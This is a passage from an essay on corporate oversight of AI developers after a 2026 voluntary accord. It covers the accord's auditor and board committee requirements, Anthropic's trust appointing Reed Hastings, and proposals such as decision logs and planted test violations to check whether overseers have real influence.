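On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord on AI oversight. Each company is to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Ideally, the internal controls catch problems early, the auditor checks whether the controls work, and the committee makes the managers fix what the auditor finds.

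Having the auditor report to directors won't work if the managers pick the auditor and also helped pick those directors. The accord is voluntary, so a company that dismissed its auditor would break its promise but not the law. Anthropic's trust could help, because the directors it elects have less reason to protect the managers. At a company whose founder controls the votes, a board committee can't be more independent than the founder allows.

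### A decision that somebody changed

The trust's most visible actions so far are its appointments. In 2025 it put Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings on the board. The trust's chair praised his leadership experience and philanthropic work in Advanced Television's *Netflix’s Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025), and Daniela Amodei called him an ideal addition. The appointment shows that the trust uses its power, but not that it does so independently, since the company might well have chosen the same person. Electing a director the founders opposed, or removing one they wanted to keep, would be much stronger evidence of independence.

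The best evidence that the overseers have influence would be a decision they changed. To make such changes visible, the company could log its plan before it consults the trustees, evaluators or board committee, then log their advice and the final decision. Suppose the company planned 20 releases over two years, delayed three after objections and went ahead with two despite objections. Outsiders could then use the log to examine those five cases. The company could keep the details secret for a year or two if publishing them immediately would create a security risk.

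A log with no objections would be as ambiguous as the Polish advisers' low override rate. The company may have planned carefully because it knew the trustees were watching, or the trustees may have missed every problem. To tell these apart, an independent panel could read the papers for all 20 releases as they stood at the time, without knowing what the trustees had said. If the panel had serious doubts about five releases and the trustees had asked about only one, the trustees were missing problems or keeping quiet about them.

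Embedded evaluators are easier to test. An outside body could arrange with a few senior people to plant a harmless violation, such as a record of a safety test that nobody ran. It would then check how long the evaluators took to find the record, whether they reported it, and whether the report reached the board and the public without anyone softening it.
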